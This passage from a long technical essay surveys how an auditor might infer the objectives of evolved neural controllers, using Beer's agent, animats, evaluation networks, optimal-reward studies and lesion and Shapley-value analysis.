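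The agent slides left and right while objects fall towards it one at a time. Seven rays measure the distance to whatever is above it and feed seven sensory neurons, which connect to five interneurons and then to two motor neurons. The fitness function rewarded the agent for being directly under circles when they landed and far from diamonds. Each neuron's state s follows the equation

τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ

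where τ sets how slowly the neuron reacts, w is the strength of a connection, g and θ adjust the neuron's sensitivity, I is the input from a sensor, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps outputs between 0 and 1. The search set all of these except the sensor input and σ.

After 80 generations, the best agent scored 99.83 per cent on the 24 drops used for selection and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 random ones. It moves under the object, sweeps back and forth beneath it, and then either settles there or leaves.

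Beer first established what the agent responds to. The circle fits exactly inside the diamond, so the two shapes differ only at the corners, three of which are visible to the agent. He tested all eight combinations of these corners. A corner on either side made the agent leave, while the bottom corner made almost no difference, which suggested that the agent responds to width. Tests with ellipses, wedges and plain lines confirmed this. The circles were 30 units wide and the diamonds about 42, and the agent's dividing line was about 33. Width was a proxy for shape because every narrow object in the scored situations was a circle.

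Besides narrow objects, the agent also caught many shapes between a circle and a diamond that were about 40 wide and nearly diamonds. To explain this, Beer plotted how the object's position relative to the agent and the output of one interneuron changed during a fall. The paths form two bundles, one for objects that start on the left and one for those that start on the right, which wind around each other as the agent sweeps. With a circle, the bundles cross three times and then merge at the midline, where the agent comes to rest. With a wider object, everything happens earlier and the bundles miss the merging point. But at a width of about 40, they merge at their third crossing instead, and the agent catches the object.

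If this is right, widening the object further should make the bundles merge at the second crossing and then at the first. Beer therefore predicted that the agent would catch diamonds in two more ranges of width. He tested diamonds up to 100 wide and found both ranges, one from about 48 to 54 and the other starting at about 59. The agent had not encountered objects of these widths during selection.

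He then looked for the cause of the merging. For each object position, he calculated the speed the agent would eventually reach if the object stayed there. This speed is zero in a region around the midline, because inhibition outweighs excitation when the object covers the five central rays. The neurons take time to respond, so the agent keeps overshooting the midline. With a circle, the agent's last sweep ends inside the zero-speed region. A wider object enlarges the neighbouring regions that push the agent away, so the agent leaves.

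Beer found no neuron or group of neurons that stood for circles, corners or width. He also found no single moment of decision, since swapping the circle for a diamond could change the outcome until late in the fall. This is a problem for an auditor who hopes to find an objective stored in the network. But the analysis predicted behaviour in new situations, which is a large part of what an audit needs. The most accurate report would be that the agent catches objects less than about 33 wide and, because of its timing, certain wider ones. It would be a mistake to invent a goal that covered them all.

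Other evolved agents have parts with clearer roles. *Guided Self-Organization of Input-Driven Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) describes agents that Williams and Beer evolved to compare two objects. In the network they analysed, one neuron's state follows the size of the first object, and another neuron determines whether the agent catches or avoids the second.

### Larger recurrent networks

Beer's account of one small agent fills 35 journal pages, and nobody could plot every neuron of a much larger network this way. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked instead for patterns in the activity as a whole. They trained recurrent controllers on mazes and video games, some with evolution strategies and some with gradient descent. Each controller attempted the same maze or game level repeatedly and kept its memory between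 attempts. Once a controller had adapted, its internal activity settled into a closed loop.

Li and colleagues tested the stability of these loops by running two copies of a controller, slightly disturbing one, and measuring how the gap between them changed. The gap tended to shrink in trained networks and grow in random ones. Similar behaviours also had loops of similar shape. The loops depend partly on what the agent sees, since each restart presents it with much the same sequence of sights. Li and colleagues argue that this repetition pulls the activity into a rhythm.

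An auditor could use such loops to sort a controller's behaviours into types, or to notice when a new situation produces an unfamiliar one. But an agent that seeks the exit of a maze and one that seeks a mark beside the exit would follow the same route, and could have very similar loops. Cruder measurements are even less informative about goals. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026), setting the interior weights of evolved agents to zero reduced their fitness by 18 to 23 per cent. This shows that the interior contributes to fitness, but not what it does.

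### The two animats

Cliff's robots and Beer's agent raise the question of whether anything inside them should be called a "goal". Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, argues that the answer depends on how the network is connected. Her animats, or artificial animals, are controlled by Markov Brains with at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements. Blocks fall one at a time, and an animat scores by catching blocks of size 1 and avoiding blocks of size 3. Of 50 populations evolved for 60,000 generations, 13 produced animats with perfect scores. Six of the 13 had feedback connections, while in the others signals only ran forwards.

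The description "tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" fits all 13 animats perfectly. Albantakis objects that this description comes from the observer, who chose the categories. She argues that information matters to an animat only if some part of the animat can be in different states and the difference affects other parts. A goal of the animat's own would have to exist in these causes and effects, and there would have to be a single entity that has the goal.

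Albantakis decides what counts as a single entity using integrated information theory, a theory developed to explain consciousness. Its measure Φ is roughly the least information a system can lose by being divided into parts. In a feedforward network, at least one part is unaffected by the rest, so Φ is zero, and Albantakis regards the network as a cascade of switches with no boundary of its own. In one of the animats with feedback, two hidden elements influence each other, so Φ is above zero and the pair counts as an entity. She thinks only a network of this second kind could have goals of its own, but she doesn't claim that this animat has any, because she thinks such goals would need an enormous number of mechanisms.

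The argument depends on a theory that many neuroscientists and philosophers reject. She accepts in her essay that a feedforward network could in principle perform any task, given enough elements and time. Two agents could then behave identically in every situation while only one had a Φ above zero, and no behavioural experiment could show that only that agent had goals. A reader who doesn't already accept the theory has little reason to use Φ to decide which agents have goals.

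An audit doesn't need Φ, because a feedforward controller can also pursue an objective, and if it steers reliably towards something harmful, the harm is the same whatever its Φ. Feedback matters to an auditor because it allows a network to hold a state after the input that caused it has gone, as C1's unit 13 does. In a harder version of the block task that needed more memory, the animats evolved more integrated networks. An agent with memory may act differently in the same situation depending on what happened earlier, so an auditor has to vary the agent's history as well as its surroundings.

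### What makes structure legible

Some networks are much easier to trace than others, partly because of the conditions under which they were selected. In experiments reported in 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved logic circuits and small neural networks. Those evolved for one fixed task were usually tangled. When the researchers alternated between tasks that combined the same subtasks in different ways, for example by requiring two patterns together and later accepting either one, the networks evolved a separate module for each subtask, because a lineage could then adapt to each change by altering only the part that combined the modules.

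Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson showed in 2013 that modules can also evolve when the task stays the same. They selected networks for good performance while penalizing connections. These networks became more modular than ones selected for performance alone, and they adapted faster to new tasks. Penalizing connections should also make auditing easier by removing leftovers such as C1's unit 0.

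The difference between legible and illegible networks is easy to see in networks that generate images. Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred images, each produced by a small network that took a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returned the pixel's colour. Visitors saw fifteen images at a time and chose one or more as parents, from which the NEAT algorithm produced the next set. A hidden neuron's activity across all the pixels also forms an image, so anyone can see what each part of the network does.

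Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, took an evolved network that drew a skull and converted it to a standard layered form without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull by gradient descent. The two pictures look identical, but the hidden neurons differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only in the output.

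Kumar and colleagues also changed individual weights to see how the picture changed. In the evolved network, one weight altered the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the skull in meaningless ways. They chose examples that showed both networks at their best, and published the full set so that readers could check their choice.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* proposes the **fractured entangled representation** hypothesis, which states that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce networks that are both fractured and entangled. In a fractured network, what should be one concept is split into disconnected pieces. In an entangled one, things that should be separate interfere with each other. As a possible sign of this in a language model, the paper reports that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils,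 pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. This is weaker evidence than the paper's comparison of networks that generate a skull image, since a model can fail at a sum for other reasons.

If an agent's controller is fractured, a correct explanation of its behaviour in one situation may not hold in another. A robot might steer towards food through one circuit in bright light and through an unrelated circuit in dim light. An auditor who traced only the first circuit could not use it to explain what the robot does in dim light.

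Whether a network is legible does not depend simply on whether it was evolved or trained by gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues cite Woolley and Stanley's 2011 paper *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, which used NEAT to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. Picbreeder's visitors had mostly selected whatever looked interesting, and the skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before any resembled a skull. Most evolved agents, including the Sussex robots, come from a search with a fixed fitness function, so an auditor should expect their networks to be closer to Woolley and Stanley's bloated ones.

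Experiments in 2026 have begun to separate the possible causes. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* describes a new version of Picbreeder in which AI models that interpret images replace the visitors. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, a skull evolved this way changed smoothly when the researchers disturbed its network, and was less fractured than one produced by gradient descent. Human taste may therefore not be essential, although a single skull is weak evidence.

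A network's wiring also affects its internal features. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the connections of a Picbreeder network, reset its other weights and retrained it by gradient descent. Some of its hidden neurons became symmetrical again. They also took a densely connected network and repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others in the same layer. This cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features clearer. They measured the effect as the share of weights they could alter slightly without making the picture unrecognisable to an AI judge. Networks cut to the same size by three standard pruning methods scored zero, so having fewer connections was not enough.

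A third approach rewards regularity directly. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained one network to draw a butterfly and a second to compress the first one's internal activity. They penalised the first network whenever its activity was hard to compress, which made its hidden neurons more regular. The same penalty helped a language-model-style network learn division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which whole numbers start again at 0 after 96. With the penalty, the network needed about a twelfth as much training to solve unseen problems.

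These methods might make evolved controllers easier to audit, but the experiments involve networks that process pictures or do arithmetic, not ones that act on their surroundings. Much of what Beer had to explain came from the timing of his agent's movements relative to the falling object. An auditor would still have to explain that timing even if the neurons were more neatly organized.

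## Reading the part of an agent that scores outcomes

Beer could explain his agent without finding anything in it that stood for a goal. Some evolved agents look more promising to audit because they contain an evaluation network, a separate part that scores how good a situation is. An auditor can present many situations to this network and record the scores, which ought to show what the agent is pursuing.

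We have reason to expect agents that learn to contain a part that scores outcomes, because something has to determine which changes in behaviour count as improvements. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that if the agent had to learn this too, that learning would need its own evaluation, and so on without end. At least one evaluation must therefore be inborn.

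### Ackley and Littman's agents

David Ackley and Michael Littman built the best-known agents of this kind in 1991. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes the experiment. The agents moved about a grid that held food, predators and hiding places. They died if they ran out of energy or a predator killed them, and those with enough energy could reproduce by copying their genomes, with mutations. Nobody wrote a fitness function, so an agent's fitness was the number of offspring it left.

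Each agent had two networks. The evaluation network turned the agent's current state into a number, and the action network chose one of four moves. The genome held the evaluation network's weights, which stayed fixed for life, and the action network's starting weights, which learning then changed. At every step the agent compared its latest evaluation with the one before. A rise made the last action more likely in future, and a fall made it less likely. Offspring inherited the genome but nothing their parents had learned.

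In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) had to reconstruct the world before rerunning it, because the original publication omitted many details, including the learning rates. In their version, the evaluation network has a single layer and 28 inputs. Most of the inputs give the nearness of the closest plant, predator, tree and so on in each direction, and the others give the agent's health and energy. Each input has one weight, so the whole inborn evaluation fits on 28 lines. A positive weight for a plant to the north means the score rises as the agent approaches a plant on that side.

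Ackley and Littman found that populations lasted longest with both learning and evolution, slightly less long with learning alone, and far less long with evolution alone. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's rerun found the same order. Over 4,000 trials of up to 2,000 steps, populations lasted an average of 1,075 steps with both, 1,015 with learning alone and 837 with evolution alone. Agents that walked at random lasted 864. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced both networks with short lists of weighted rules. Agents using these rules lasted 1,277 steps, but the study didn't test whether anyone could read the rules.

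However, the evaluation weights do not always show what an agent does. Early in Ackley and Littman's runs, the genes for evaluating nearness to food varied little across the population, while the genes for the starting actions varied more. Later the pattern reversed. As Mitchell and Forrest explain it, early agents had to learn to approach food, which they could do only if they evaluated food correctly. Later agents approached food from birth, so a mutation that spoiled the evaluation did them little harm.

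Good inborn actions can thus keep selection from removing a bad evaluation. An agent from late in such a run might walk straight to food even though its evaluation network gives food a low score. Someone reading that network's weights would expect the agent to avoid food, and would be wrong for most of a normal lifetime. But the agent keeps learning from the evaluation, so if it lived much longer than its ancestors, it might gradually stop approaching food.

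Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed this effect or measured its strength. An experiment by Batali and Grundy supports the explanation. In one of their designs, agents normally inherited both an evaluation network and an action network, which chose their actions. When the experimenters gave the action network random weights at birth, so that good inborn actions could not build up over generations, the evaluation networks evolved to match fitness more closely.

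### A printout with sixteen lines

Batali and Grundy's agents lived in worlds small enough to write out in full. One world, "small-world", has sixteen states numbered 0 to 15. Each action moves the agent one, two or three states onward, and state 0 follows state 15. Arriving in state 0, 4, 8 or 12 adds 1 to the agent's fitness, arriving in 1, 5, 9 or 13 subtracts 1, and the other states have no effect.

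The agent receives its state's number as four binary digits and no information about fitness. After each move, its evaluation network scores the new state. If the score is above 0.5, learning makes the agent more likely to repeat the action in the state where it took it. Otherwise, learning makes the action less likely there. The experimenters put the agent in every state once per round, for 100 rounds, and counted the fitness of the states it moved to.

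These are the outputs of one agent's evaluation network after 200 generations, with the even-numbered states on the left:

| State | Fitness | Output | State | Fitness | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 1.000 | 1 | −1 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.992 | 3 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 4 | +1 | 1.000 | 5 | −1 | 0.000 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.145 | 7 | 0 | 0.000 |
| 8 | +1 | 1.000 | 9 | −1 | 0.261 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.000 | 11 | 0 | 0.001 |
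| 12 | +1 | 0.984 | 13 | −1 | 0.005 |
| 14 | 0 | 0.745 | 15 | 0 | 0.000 |

Batali and Grundy measure how well such a network matches fitness by the correlation between the two columns. If fᵢ is the fitness of state i, oᵢ is the output for it, and a bar marks an average, the correlation is

r = Σ(fᵢ − f̄)(oᵢ − ō) / √[Σ(fᵢ − f̄)² × Σ(oᵢ − ō)²].

The average fitness is zero, so the numerator is the sum of fitness times output, or 3.714. The two sums under the root are 8 and 3.412, so r = 3.714/√27.30, or about 0.71, which is typical of agents with this design in small-world.

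The errors in the table are systematic, although a correlation of 0.71 alone would suggest a fairly good copy of fitness with some random error. Every state with an output above 0.5 is even, and the only even state below 0.5 is 6. Since learning depends only on whether the output passes 0.5, the objective in this printout is "be in an even-numbered state other than 6". Evenness is a proxy that the network can compute from the last binary digit alone, while fitness depends on the last two.

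The correlation could not have revealed this objective. A network that gave 1 to the four beneficial states and 0 to the rest would have a correlation of 0.82, and so would a network that gave 0 to the four harmful states and 1 to the rest. Yet the first would train an agent to seek benefits, while the second would only train it to avoid harm.

The printout predicts the agent's behaviour very well. The agent can reach an even state other than 6 from fifteen states, and after learning, its most likely action in each of the fifteen leads to such a state. Two of these choices distinguish the proxy from fitness. From state 7 the agent could go to 8 and gain a point, but it goes to 10 and gains nothing. From 11 it could go to 12, but it goes to 14.

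The same error helps the agent elsewhere. The beneficial states are four apart and the agent can move at most three, so it can't go directly from one to the next. From state 12 it can reach only 13, which is harmful, and 14 and 15, which are neutral. If the network gave high scores only to beneficial states, all three moves would count as failures, and the agent would not learn to prefer a neutral state to the harmful one. Because 14 scores 0.745, the agent learns to go there. It likewise learns to move safely out of states 0 and 8 because 2 and 10 score high. From state 4 it can reach only 5, 6 and 7, and it lacks this help because 6 scores low.

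Some error of this kind was unavoidable, because the learning rule sorts states into only two classes and fitness has three levels. Learning still worked well. The agent's most likely actions would have earned a total of 1 point across the sixteen states before learning and 10 points afterwards, out of a possible 12.

An auditor also needs to know how the rest of the agent uses the outputs. The network scores the harmful state 9 at 0.261 and the neutral state 6 at only 0.145, but the difference has no effect here because both scores are below 0.5. In Ackley and Littman's agents, which learn from the change in score between steps, a move from 6 to 9 would count as an improvement.

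Batali and Grundy examined a second agent with a different design, which learned to predict its evaluation network's output for each action and used those predictions to choose among actions. Its evaluation network had evolved in a separate simulation but gave high scores to the same seven states. In states 8 and 9, however, the agent never learned to predict anything but zero for any action, so it moved at random and sometimes went from state 8 into the harmful state 9. The evaluation network gave state 9 a score of zero, but that score did not influence the agent's choice.

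### An evaluation that depends on a faulty model

Another of Batali and Grundy's designs is closer to what people usually mean by planning. The agent has a model network that predicts the state each action would lead to. The evaluation network scores each predicted state, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest score. Only the model network learns, and it learns directly from what happens after each move.

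In one such agent from small-world, the evaluation network scored state 12 at 0.2235, state 8 at 0.2147, and no other state above 0.01. From the network alone, the agent appears to seek states 8 and 12 and to be almost indifferent to states 0 and 4, which are just as good for it.

That reading is wrong because a score matters only if the model predicts its state. The first binary digit of its predictions is always 1, so the model never predicts states 0 to 7, and their scores have no effect. After learning, the second digit is always close to 0, which also rules out state 12, so the highest score in the printout does not influence the trained agent's behaviour.

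Only states 8 to 11 remain. This simplification is useful because fitness depends on the last two digits, so replacing the first two loses no information about fitness. The model often gets the last two digits wrong too, but mostly in ways that do little harm. From state 0, it predicts state 10 for one action and state 9 for the other three. The evaluation network gives state 10 a score of 0.0014 and state 9 a score of 0.0001, so the agent takes the first action. That action actually leads to state 2, which is neutral, while two of the others lead to state 1, which is harmful. Rounding the scores to two decimal places would have erased the difference that keeps the agent away from state 1.

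In eleven of the sixteen states, the trained agent favours actions that its model predicts will lead to state 8, but it can reach state 8 from only three of those states. In six of the eleven, the favoured move always earns a point, for example from 1 to 4, from 10 to 12 and from 13 to 0. In this agent, "8" works more like a label for a good destination than a state number.

Batali and Grundy trace this arrangement to the agents' history. In early generations the evaluation networks were poor, so an accurate model gave an agent no advantage. Agents did well when the errors of their two networks happened to compensate for each other, and later selection preserved the combination. Over the generations, the agents' scores improved while the models' average error grew slightly, although every model was learning from true outcomes.

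In a related design, both networks stayed fixed throughout each agent's life. In one world, these agents evolved good behaviour even though their evaluations correlated negatively with fitness on average, so an auditor who read only the evaluations would have had reason to think the agents sought harm.

An auditor can still read the two networks together by running all 64 combinations of the sixteen states and four actions through the model and then the evaluation network. The resulting table shows what the agent will tend to do in every state. But the table only lists choices, and it is provably impossible to separate an objective from the planning that serves it using choices alone, so the auditor still has to examine the two networks to find out what each contributes.

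### Why the best reward is seldom fitness itself

These mismatches might seem to be accidents of small, badly made networks. In 2010 Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gave a general reason to expect them. They considered an agent that learns to maximise a reward, a number that an internal critic gives it at every step. The reward function r determines these numbers, and the fitness function F scores the agent's whole history h. The best reward function is then

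r* = arg max over r of E[F(h)],

where E is an average over the environments the agent may be born into and over the histories that follow. In words, r* is the reward function that produces the highest average fitness when this particular agent tries to maximise it. Rewarding fitness directly is one of the candidates, so r* can never do worse than that, and it may do much better.

One of their experiments used a simulated bird on a three-by-three grid whose rows were corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and whenever the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The bird could see a worm only when they were in the same square. Its fitness was the number of worms it ate in 10,000 steps.

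The bird planned its moves using a model that it built from experience. The model assumed that the bird's present observations contained everything relevant, which was false, because where the bird had already looked also indicated where the worm could be. Singh and colleagues searched over rewards of the form

r = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The second term rewards actions that the bird has not tried recently.

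When rewarded only for eating, the bird ate 1.1 worms on average. Its model kept predicting food where it had eaten before, and the bird got stuck. With no reward, it moved at random and ate 60.5 worms. The best reward had a = 0.147 and b = 0.989, and with it the bird ate 408.7 worms.

Under that reward, repeating an action after a gap of ten steps earns about 0.89, six times the bonus for a meal. An auditor who read the two weights would report that the bird mainly seeks variety and has a minor interest in food. That report would describe the reward accurately and help predict what the bird does in new surroundings. For example, if the worm always returned to the same place, a bird with this reward would probably keep visiting the empty corridors between meals. But the bird found most of its food because of the large weight on variety, so it would be wrong to treat that weight as a defect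 or as a sign of an objective unrelated to feeding.

A second experiment put food in boxes that the agent had to open. In one condition the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function penalised a hungry agent less for opening a box (−0.01) than for being hungry otherwise (−0.05). Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and learning the way to them, so they were ready when the food arrived. An auditor examining either the reward or the behaviour during that period would have inferred an objective that had so far earned no fitness.

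Singh and colleagues argue that a major function of such rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations, such as a short life or a faulty model. They cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who reached a related conclusion about people. A person who fully understood cause and effect in the world would have the most descendants by wanting descendants, but anyone else benefits from wanting food and sex as well. A reward function therefore suits a particular agent rather than agents in general. If the bird could remember which corridors it had checked, a different pair of weights would probably serve it better, even though its fitness function would be the same.

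### Internal teachers and evolved reward programs

Some internal signals guide learning without scoring outcomes. In 1993 Stefano Nolfi and Domenico Parisi evolved agents that looked for food on a grid, with inputs for the direction and distance of the nearest item. Some outputs of each network chose the next move. Others supplied a target for those outputs, and after every move, gradient descent adjusted the network's modifiable weights to bring its choices closer to the target. Nolfi and Parisi reported that these self-teaching networks did better than networks whose evolved weights stayed fixed for life.

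A printout of the teaching outputs would be less informative than the table of sixteen states, because it would show the move the agent is learning to make in each situation but not the purpose of the move. The outputs may be hard to interpret even as instructions. Batali and Grundy describe the signals in Nolfi and Parisi's agents as unpredictable but useful, much like the distorted evaluations in their own agents.

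Nolfi and Floreano (1999), in *Learning and Evolution*, explain why selection might produce signals of this kind. Evolution scores an agent's whole life with a single number, whereas the agent's sensors supply information at every step. That information reflects the agent's performance only indirectly, but evolution may be able to convert it into rewards or teaching signals.

They also describe an experiment in which the learning signal did not score finding or eating food. Nolfi and his colleagues selected agents for the amount of food they found, but during life the agents learned only to predict their next sensor readings, which gave the angle and distance of the nearest food. The agents became better at finding food as they learned, and their populations reached higher fitness than populations without learning. The only error that learning reduced was prediction error, but the agents'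 movements took them to food, so it would be wrong to infer that they pursued accurate predictions.

*Habitats* evolves reward programs and scores each trained controller under every reward in the population. A reward and its controller survive only if that controller beats all the others, and a random one, on that reward. A controller can lose on the reward it was trained on because training time is limited. In one run with a simulated card table, a controller trained on a reward called "The Composite Arithmetic Solver" outscored several other controllers on their own rewards and displaced them.

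The reward program that trained a controller is therefore not always the objective that best describes it. Two programs that look different may also produce the same behaviour, which is why *Habitats* measures diversity by what the controllers do rather than by code. An auditor could borrow the grid of scores from *Habitats* by writing down several candidate objectives and testing how well one controller does on each. The grid can only compare the candidates the auditor thought to include, and a controller like the one from the card table would come top on several of them.

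## Removing parts, decoding activity and replaying ancestry

Most evolved controllers contain no evaluation network, and many are too complex to trace by hand. An auditor can still silence part of such a controller and see what the agent can no longer do. Neurologists have long learned about the brain from patients with injuries, but an auditor can run far more experiments on an evolved agent, because any neuron can be silenced and restored, and the trial repeated thousands of times.

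### A neuron that switches between searching and grazing

In *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (1999) evolved agents that looked for food on a 30-by-30 grid. Thirty food items lay in a 10-by-10 zone in the south-western corner, and 250 poison items lay all over the grid. Each agent lived for 150 steps, and its fitness was the number of food items it ate minus the number of poison items it ate, divided by 30.

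Each agent had four probes, covering its own cell and the three cells ahead, that detected walls and items but did not distinguish food from poison. A fifth probe distinguished food from poison, but only directly under the agent, and gave random readings in empty cells. Some agents also had a sensor for their coordinates. Eating took a step because the agent had to stand still.

Each controller had between 15 and 50 neurons. Four drove the motors, five were sensory (seven in agents with the position sensor), and the rest were hidden. Every neuron except the sensory ones received connections from all the others. The search ran for 10,000 to 30,000 generations with 100 agents in each.

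The best agents had two modes, exploration and grazing. When exploring, they drove in straight lines and ignored items to either side. When grazing, they turned to inspect those items and stayed within a small area. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues held individual neurons on or off while the agents moved, and found that a single neuron controlled the switch between the modes. They called it a **command neuron**, the biologists' term for a neuron that triggers a whole pattern of behaviour, as some do in crayfish and sea slugs.

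One agent without a position sensor normally took 56 steps to reach the food zone and 24 steps to return after leaving it. With the command neuron held on, it arrived just as quickly but took 94 steps to return. With the neuron held off, it took 114 steps to arrive and 15 to return.

These lesions show what the neuron controls, but not what switches it on and off. In agents with a position sensor, the neuron was off in and around the food zone and on everywhere else. Agents that could not sense their location had a neuron with a similar map of activity. In these agents, eating switched the neuron off, and it came back on at random, after about five steps on average. Food lay only in the zone, so an agent that had just eaten was usually still there.

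The researchers then moved the food zone to the middle of the northern wall. Agents with the position sensor kept grazing in the old south-western corner and scored almost nothing, while agents that relied on their last meal grazed in the new zone. An auditor who had only lesioned the command neurons would have described both as switching between exploring and grazing, and could not have told whether an agent's rule was to graze in that corner or to graze where it had just eaten.

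### Why single lesions mislead

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues also took an agent without a position sensor and held each hidden neuron in turn at its average activity. Only the loss of the command neuron significantly reduced fitness. The other hidden neurons still matter as a group, because their combined activity supplies the irregular input that switches the command neuron back on. The researchers warn that a single constant neuron could not replace them all. Presumably the agent could lose any one of them because the others still supplied enough irregularity.

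Redundant parts cause a similar problem. In *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats* (2011), experimenters deleted the logic gates of Markov Brains one at a time, and redundant gates sometimes masked the loss. They also tested individual nodes by forcing every gate that read a node to read 0, and then 1. The node was serving as a constant if only one value reduced fitness, and was storing or processing information if both did.

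The simplest case has two units, A and B, and an agent that scores 1 if it reaches food and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose either unit alone can steer the agent to food, so each is a spare for the other. Removing either one leaves the score at 1, but removing both drops it to 0. Single lesions would therefore make both units look unimportant. The table compares these spares with partners, which work only together.

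| Units left intact | Score with spares | Score with partners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

Single lesions are also misleading when two parts only work together. Removing either part lowers the agent's score by 1 point, so the two losses add up to 2, although the agent had only 1 point to lose.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a fairer way to divide credit in 1953, for people who earn something jointly. Imagine that the parts join the system one at a time in a random order, and that each receives credit for the change in score when it joins. A part's **Shapley value** is its average credit over all possible orders:

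γᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(Sᵢ(R) ∪ {i}) − v(Sᵢ(R))]

Here n is the number of parts, R runs through the n! orders in which they can join, Sᵢ(R) is the set of parts that join before part i, and v(S) is the score when only the parts in S are intact.

Two units can join in two orders. If A joins first, it raises the score from 0 to 1 and B adds nothing. If B joins first, B gets the point and A adds nothing. For the spares, therefore,

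γ_A = (1 + 0)/2 = ½ and γ_B = (0 + 1)/2 = ½.

The two values add up to the intact agent's score, and a part that makes no difference in any combination would get 0.

Partners also get ½ each, since whichever is added second gets the whole point. An auditor who wants to disable a behaviour needs to know which kind of pair it depends on, because removing one unit disables the behaviour if the two are partners but has no effect if they are spares. An interaction term distinguishes the two cases. It is the value of the pair together minus the value of each unit when the other is missing, which gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the spares and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the partners.

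Evolved agents were an early testing ground for such methods. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) assigned each neuron a contribution, chosen so that the contributions predicted the effect of removing several neurons at once. These predictions were significantly better than ones based on single lesions. Multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, introduced soon afterwards, calculates Shapley values from many combined lesions. A system with n parts has 2ⁿ combinations, so researchers usually test a sample. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) extended the method to foraging controllers with up to 100 elements.

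### An agent that counts to seven

In *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin (2006) made the foraging task harder by requiring an agent to stand on food for an exact number of steps and close its mouth on the last one. They analysed an agent that had evolved to wait seven steps. Its network had ten non-sensory neurons, with 100 connections among them.

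To find which neurons were involved in counting, they disrupted connections only while the agent stood on food, and measured the share of the food items it reached that it ate. They disrupted a connection by making the neuron that fed it fire at random at its usual average rate, which destroyed the signal's timing but preserved its average strength. Only four of the ten neurons took part in the counting.

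The researchers could then trace the circuit. Food activates neuron 4, which excites neuron 7. Neuron 7 accumulates charge over three steps and fires on the sixth. Its firing switches off neuron 4, which controls the mouth, so the mouth closes on the seventh step and the agent eats. The researchers thought it almost impossible to identify this circuit among 100 connections without lesions.

Recordings of the neurons' activity would have suggested that different neurons mattered most. Saggie-Wexler and colleagues calculated how often each neuron's stored charge changed whether it fired, and compared this with how much the stored charge contributed to fitness. Neuron 7's stored charge affected its firing in only about 3 per cent of the agent's steps, but contributed more to fitness than any other neuron's. Stored charge affected firing most often in neurons 5 and 8, where it contributed little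 to fitness.

### Lesioning a network that plays Space Invaders

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) lesioned every neuron and connection in a small network that played Space Invaders. In this game, the player dodges and shoots descending aliens. They evolved the network with NEAT, in 32 separate runs with 128 candidates per generation. Each run stopped after 128 generations or when a candidate reached 1,200 points. They kept the network with the highest score, 1,300.

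A separate network compressed each frame of the game into six numbers, and the player network received the numbers for two frames. The player had twelve input neurons, one hidden neuron and six output neurons, one for each possible action, joined by 51 working connections. Over many games it averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. When the researchers fed it noise instead of the game, its average fell to 175.

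They first removed each element on its own and had the damaged network play 512 sets of 16 games. Removing neuron 0 and all eleven of its connections had almost no effect. But removing just one of those eleven, the neuron's connection to itself, did more damage than removing any other.

Neuron 0 stands for the action "do nothing". Input −4 excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without that inhibition, neuron 0 overrides the other actions and the player freezes. If the connection from input −4 is also removed, neuron 0 never becomes active enough to override the other actions, and the score recovers. This resembles the Sprague effect in neurology, in which a second brain lesion restores behaviour that the first one disrupted.

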